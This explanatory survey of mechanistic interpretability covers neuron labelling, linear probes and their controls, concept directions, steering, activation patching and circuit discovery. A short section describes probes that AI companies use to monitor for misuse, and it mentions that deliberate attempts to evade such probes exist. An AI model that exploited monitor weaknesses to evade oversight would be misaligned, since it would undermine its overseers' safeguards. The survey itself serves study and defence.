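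### Neurons for people and ideas

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described single neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. They found these neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responded to Donald Trump. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* compares the Trump neuron to the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that Quiroga and colleagues reported in the human brain in 2005.

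Combining words and images also made CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. The neurons found in CLIP show that a single neuron can track something more abstract than an object's appearance. Researchers picked out the clearest cases, so these examples can't be used to estimate how many concepts have such a neuron.

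### Cats, foxes and cars

By then this family of methods already had a problem, because some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. To improve the pictures, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, grouped the images that excite a neuron into clusters, averaged 15 images from each cluster, and started activation maximisation from each average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, this gave separate pictures of rows of produce and of a shop front, which are different views of one concept.

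Some hidden neurons in the layers just before the output were harder to explain. One neuron's picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that most excited the neuron also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether the neuron stood for "something underwater" or combined separate concepts. They tried two more methods, including layerwise relevance propagation, but neither settled the question.

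*Feature Visualization* described a neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars, which have no obvious common theme. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs became known as polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers at first found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

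Researchers had hoped to name each neuron and then read the weights between named neurons as steps in a calculation. Polysemantic neurons threatened this plan as well as the labels, because a strong weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron might mean that the later one responds to cats, cars or both. An active neuron would be just as ambiguous to anyone using it to monitor a model. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* calls polysemantic neurons the crisis of the field's first wave and notes that neuroscientists had known of similar neurons in brains since perhaps 1998.

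Researchers did not agree on the cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three candidates: concepts may lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, noise during training may spread each concept over several neurons, or the network may represent more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). Superposition became the leading explanation, and researchers turned away from single neurons as a result. Cammarata, who had worked on InceptionV1, argued in 2026 that they had misread the evidence.

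### Asking GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

Labelling by hand was also slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had one language model label the neurons of another. They collected exciting inputs instead of creating them, and processed each neuron in three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe:

1. **Explain.** Run GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 pieces of text. Show GPT-4 the 20 that excite the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
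2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the explanation without the real activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

The loop covered all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In its summary of the work, OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, which was discouraging because the method was meant for the largest models.

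A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because GPT-4 missed a real pattern, or because GPT-4 simulated a good explanation badly. GPT-4 did worse than people at both explaining and simulating, so the results don't set an upper limit on how many neurons are interpretable.

High-scoring explanations could also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron responds to all the texts that fit its explanation and to no others, and whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

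Researchers have since tried to make the explanations fit the neurons more closely. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises most methods for still giving each neuron a single description. It groups the texts that excite a neuron into clusters and describes each cluster, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with images ten years earlier.

Bills and colleagues also tried explaining directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions they found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Part of the gap exists because only the directions were selected for high scores. Still, the result showed that GPT-2 contains directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron.

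## Probes and concept directions

In probing, researchers pick a concept, such as verb tense, and then look for a direction in activation space that reveals it. This reverses the order used in single-neuron studies, where researchers pick a neuron and then look for a concept that activates it. The direction can span thousands of neurons, so it matters less if many of them are polysemantic.

### How a linear probe works

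Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish the past tense from the present. Training a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each one "past" or "present".
2. Run the model on every sentence, with its weights fixed, and store the activations h of one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the examples. It computes p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the probability of "past", w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.
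4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the examples left out of step 3.
5. Repeat for every layer and compare.

The weight vector w is the direction. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the probe has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. If the activations are h = (2, 1), then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so p = σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73 and the probe predicts "past".

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, at each stage of the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict the picture's class. The probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 76% about halfway through the network and 31% near the end. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, because the network computes them from the earlier ones. A probe therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can read the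 information, not how much there is.

The same work included an early warning that probes can become more accurate at later layers even when the network has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, random weights alone reduced the probes' error from 8% on the pixels to 2% on later layers.

### Sentence structure in BERT

Language researchers began using probes at about the same time. As Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, the field grew quickly once transformers became dominant. Many early studies found that lower layers encode local features of the text. Researchers often studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in hidden words.

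Most probes look for a label on a single word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" is one link away from "chef" but four from "store", the word right before it. Their probe is a table of weights B that defines a squared distance between the activations of words i and j:

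d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B to bring this distance as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, across all pairs of words in thousands of sentences. Suppose B moves "was" to the point (0, 0), "chef" to (1, 0) and "store" to (1, √3). The squared distances are then 1 from "was" to "chef", 4 from "was" to "store" and 3 from "chef" to "store", exactly the numbers of links in the tree.

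Joining the words with the shortest possible set of links turns the distances into a tree. For the larger version of BERT, this method recovered 82.5% of the correct links. Joining each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and a probe on a network with a randomly initialised layer recovered 59.8%. The probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in the model, so the tree takes up a small part of the activation space.

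*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) questioned what was special about the structural probe's distance. A simple parser with the same number of weights, trained on the same activations, beat the probe by 11.1 percentage points in English on one measure, though the probe did better on another. Researchers still use the structural probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), for example, fits one to each stage of the residual stream and scores each grammatical relation separately.

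### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can succeed because the activations encode grammar, or because they identify the word and the probe has memorised which label goes with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure memorisation. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used it wherever the word appeared. "Ran" might become an adjective in every sentence. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined

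selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity can also change which one seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes on the first layer may be more accurate simply because the word is easier to identify there.

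*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected that this control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble a language task. The control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

Later researchers have adapted the control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average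 of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Restricting a probe's size or its training data also exposes memorisation, but researchers have to choose the restriction. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is 1 bit when p = ½ and about 5.5 bits when the probe gives 45 labels equal probability.

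The sender first transmits the labels for 0.1% of the data, using a code that treats every label as equally likely. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on this data, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion of labels. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the message is short.

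On ELMo's first layer, a large probe was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on the random ones. The difference in message length was much clearer, at 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones. On the input layer, where each word has the same activations in every sentence, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the message for the random labels was still longer (302,000 bits against 173,000).

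### Readable but not used

None of these measures shows that the network itself uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless during training. The researchers trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then trained probes to detect tense in new sentences. For one typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

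Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which others had trained on large amounts of text. When the researchers trained a network on ordinary data with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a probe may detect information that came with the embeddings and that the network never needed. A probe may even work on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one that could, to some extent, tell positive from negative film reviews using a BERT with random weights. The paper recommends comparing every probe with one trained on such a network, which removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

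A more direct test is to delete the property and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, the removal step is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

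In the two-neuron example, h = (2, 1) becomes h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·h′ is 0 for this and every other input, so the old probe always gives the same output.

Removing directions can do damage whatever they stand for. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore removed an equal number of random directions. They used the final layer of a BERT with 768 activations per word, which predicted words correctly about 94% of the time before any removal:

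| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

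BERT evidently depends on parts of speech. Probes can easily detect where a phrase starts from BERT's representations, yet removing that information did not reduce its word-prediction accuracy. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence that BERT depends on them than the drop suggests, because the removal took out 738 of 768 directions and most other information with them. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe could detect a property and how much removing it reduced accuracy, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

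BERT could also see the words it was predicting in this test, which made the task much easier than its original one. With the words hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore use a property for one task and not another. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that repeated removal also makes random changes to the activations, and that two newer techniques delete the chosen property with less damage to the rest.

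### Testing a concept direction

Image researchers had already combined a concept direction with a test of its effect on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called their technique TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's score for "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
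2. Train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart in one layer. Its direction v is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly along v. This is S = ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If it is positive for 80 of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

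Training on any two sets of pictures produces a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the concept's scores with the scores of directions trained only on random pictures. Those random scores are often close to 0.5 but need not equal it.

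The technique confirmed some expected links, such as red for fire engines, and it could expose bias. The three pictures of stripes that ranked highest along a direction for "CEO" were all pinstripes. Unlike a saliency map, a TCAV score describes a whole class and a concept that the user chose. But like other gradient methods, it captures only the effect of small changes. It also doesn't measure how large the effect is, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

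### Looking for truth without labels

Probes and TCAV both need labelled examples. That is a problem if the goal is to find out what a model knows and people do not. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with logic. Each yes-or-no question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, first subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the last word itself gives less away. It then trains a probe that assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts and minimises

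loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises uncertain answers, because assigning 0.5 to everything would otherwise give a loss of zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers scored 67.2% after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. When the researchers showed the model UnifiedQA examples with wrong answers first, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each end of the direction taken as "true" and kept the better result, because the loss doesn't determine which end is which.

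Features other than truth can also satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring it to zero. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

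The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many probes detected the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, they added a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to struggle in the same way to separate what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe. A search for a model's belief that it is being tested could also have this problem, since a model can represent someone else's suspicion of a test without sharing it.

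### Adding the direction back

In 2023 several groups began using directions to change a model as well as to read it. The simplest recipe, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". One runs the model on both, records the activations h₊ and h₋ at the same layer, and adds their difference to the activations for a new prompt:

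h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The number c sets the strength. Both c and the layer have to be found by trial, and middle layers worked best. With a single pair, the difference also contains everything else that distinguishes the two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs, which reduces this noise, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

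In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading concepts in a model with controlling them. To read a concept such as honesty, they inserted many texts into a template asking about "the amount of" honesty, recorded the activations and fitted a linear model to find the concept's direction. They could then use the same kind of direction to control the model. They reported an 18.1-point gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They drew on neuroscience that explains thought by patterns of activity across many neurons, not by connections between individual ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to work on word embeddings in the 2010s, when researchers solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors.

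Steering partly answers the objection that a model may not use a property that a probe can read. If adding a direction makes a model more honest, later layers must respond to that direction. But adding too much of it can produce activations that never occur without steering, and the model's response to those may not show how it normally produces its output. Steering uses directions found by probing and, like causal interventions, is judged by whether the output changes as predicted.

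### Probes as monitors

By 2026, AI companies were using probes to monitor their own systems for misuse, mainly because probes need little extra compute. Running a model already produces the activations that a probe uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model. Using a second language model to check every conversation would take far more compute than a probe.

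Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a system to stop people from extracting dangerous information. It combines linear probes with separate classifiers, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that takes more computation. The system needed one fortieth of the computation of a simpler design that checked every exchange in full, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) reports on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini.

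A probe can be a useful monitor even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, as long as its warnings are reliable. The difficulty is then that a probe that learned a shortcut may fail on new kinds of input. Google DeepMind found that existing probe designs did badly on long texts after training on short ones. New designs helped with length, but handling other changes, such as long conversations and deliberate attempts to evade the probe, also required more varied training data. The best results for a given cost came from letting the probe handle most cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model.

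Probes are also a natural baseline for newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, because anyone who can label examples of a concept can train a probe for it in minutes. To improve on a probe, a more elaborate method has to find something the probe misses or work where no labels are available.

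## Causal interventions and circuits

Deleting or adding a direction tests whether a model uses a concept that a probe can detect. From about 2020, many researchers made such interventions their main tool and applied them to individual components to learn which ones produce a behaviour and how they work together. A dispute over attention maps had shown how easily people could mistake a number inside a network for the reason behind its output.

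### Attention maps as explanations

Many language classifiers had an attention layer before the transformer existed. A recurrent network processed the text word by word and produced a list of activations for each word. The attention layer assigned the words weights that summed to 1 and passed the weighted average of their activations to the final classifier. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and took the highlighted words as the reason for the output.

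Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights explain a prediction only if they agree with other measures of importance and if different weights would change the prediction. Neither condition held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one negative review, attention fell mainly on "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65, probably because a recurrent network's activations for one word also contain information about its neighbours, while these networks' activations do not.

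Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for each review separately, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. They also saw a heatmap as one of several possible explanations. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On a news task, giving every word the same weight lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

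They then trained rival models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and compared the two sets of weights by feeding each into a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival ones, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. But on a medical task the rival weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the point of the dispute, because input scores were already designed to show which words mattered.

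### Overwriting one activation

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) wanted a method that connects a model's internals to its output, which neither probes nor behavioural tests do. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, they borrowed one from statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on health from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues applied the same analysis to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in the role of the aspirin.

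After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of the swap is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find how much of the effect passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the activation it has for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

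The same operation, under the name activation patching, became the standard way to locate a behaviour in a language model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a pair of prompts:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store all activations. The model favours "Paris".
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. The model favours "Rome".
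3. **Patched run.** Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored one from the clean run.
4. **Comparison.** In each run, subtract the model's score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris" to get the difference D, then compute

patching effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7 = 0.5, so patching this one component restores half of the preference for "Paris". Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every component shows which ones are important.

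Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying determines what the experiment shows. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. If the behaviour requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone changes nothing.

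Patching also finds only what differs between the prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that identify the answer as a country.

How researchers corrupt the prompt can also change the result. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend swapping names instead.

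### Testing a whole algorithm

A patching effect shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it first adds x and y and stores the sum at a certain location. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activations at that location, and copies them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output must change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the prediction for all pairs of inputs, the location plays the same causal role as x + y in the hypothesized algorithm.

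They applied the test to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure, but an older recurrent network with 46% accuracy did not. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) developed the idea into a general theory that also covers variables spread over many neurons.

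Researchers have to propose an algorithm before they can test it, and more than one algorithm may pass the test, as happened with the exclusive-or networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

### From curves to names

Patching works on any component, but a list of important components doesn't explain how they produce the output. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in the 1990s had already attempted such explanations, for example by describing small recurrent networks as machines that step between a few states. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) started the modern programme with three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

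The best-developed example came from the image classifier InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in one layer that together respond to curves of every orientation, whatever their colour, texture or brightness. They are active at only about 10% of positions in an image. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights that build these neurons from simpler ones, then wrote weights by hand for an artificial version that behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence that they understood the algorithm, because researchers who had misread it would be very unlikely to rebuild it. But the evidence covers only a few neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret also help represent interpretable features. Another circuit, which links car and dog neurons, became evidence for superposition.

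In language models, the best-known component is the induction head. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "Durs" and copying what followed it. This takes two attention heads. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. To detect induction heads, researchers feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, which knowledge of language doesn't help it predict. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appear early in training, at the same time as models suddenly get better at using earlier text. They had causal evidence that the heads produce this ability in small models, but only correlational evidence in larger ones.

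Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attempted a complete account of one natural behaviour. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", and it gets such sentences right 99.3% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which overwrites a head's contribution to one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads, which carry out three main steps:

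1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and pass on its earlier position.
2. At the last word, other heads use this signal to turn attention away from "John".
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some induction heads contribute to step 1 by signaling a position instead of predicting the next token. Knowing what a head usually does is therefore not enough to determine what it does in a new circuit.

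Wang and colleagues cited Jain and Wallace as a reason to set formal standards for explanations. The first standard was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. When they replaced all other heads' activations with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. A simpler circuit matched the full model even more closely, but it left out heads that matter in other conditions. When the researchers switched off all the name-movers in the full model, the preference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over.

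They therefore added a test of completeness: the circuit and the full model should respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed for random groups of heads, but a targeted search found groups for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original preference. The explanation also left out the MLP layers, even though the model fails at the task without them.

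The explanation did correctly predict that repeating "Mary" would confuse the model, which is supposed to find the answer by discarding the repeated name. Inserting "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

### Automating the search

Finding each circuit took a long series of experiments guided by intuition. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with a program called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. ACDC works backward from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the replacement shifts the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen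 threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the task with Mary and John, however, ACDC tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold, the corrupted prompts and the measure of success.

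Conmy and colleagues also ran a control with "reset" networks, which lack the trained ability. All methods matched the trained network's output much better than the reset networks' output, which is a good sign. But two rival methods, one that ranked heads and one that learned which components to keep, could also find apparent circuits in a reset network when they replaced removed activations with zeros.

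Testing edges one at a time is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching estimates every edge's effect at once by multiplying the change in the edge's signal between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that signal. This takes two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate can fail where the output has levelled off, as gradient maps do. A popular variant uses integrated gradients to address this.

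People still have to choose the task, write the paired prompts and work out what each component does. A whole MLP layer also explains little as a node in a circuit diagram, so the attribution graphs of 2025 connect learned features instead of heads and layers.

### Disputed measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually score a circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for the right answer, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component corrupted. A circuit that does as well as the network scores 1. The formula leaves open what "keeping" a circuit means. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

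A high score may also conceal that a circuit mixes unrelated mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using arithmetic problems, sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an even mixture of the two:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on names |
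|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Names | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The first two circuits hardly work on each other's task, so the model handles the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit scores well on both, so a researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would not discover the mistake from its scores.

The circuit with the higher faithfulness score is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Sometimes the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts. To address such problems, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses six tests instead of one, including repeating the search on resampled data and comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size.

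### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit with a perfect score may not be the only one for its task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the task with Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, even with all other edges set to zero.

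The backup heads found by Wang and colleagues take over only after damage, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that both of their circuits are active in the undamaged model. They also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, such alternative circuits must exist, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that different sets of edges have nearly the same total effect.

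There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Chen and colleagues' main search learned which edges to keep and set the rest to zero, which together had produced apparent circuits in reset networks. The test was also loose, since a circuit only had to rank "Mary" above "John" to pass. When Chen and colleagues made another search method match the model's full output probabilities instead, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Twenty different circuits also shared 11 edges, which scored over 90% on their own. But after dividing the sentences by the order of the names, Chen and colleagues found working circuits for each half that avoided the three most important of these shared edges.

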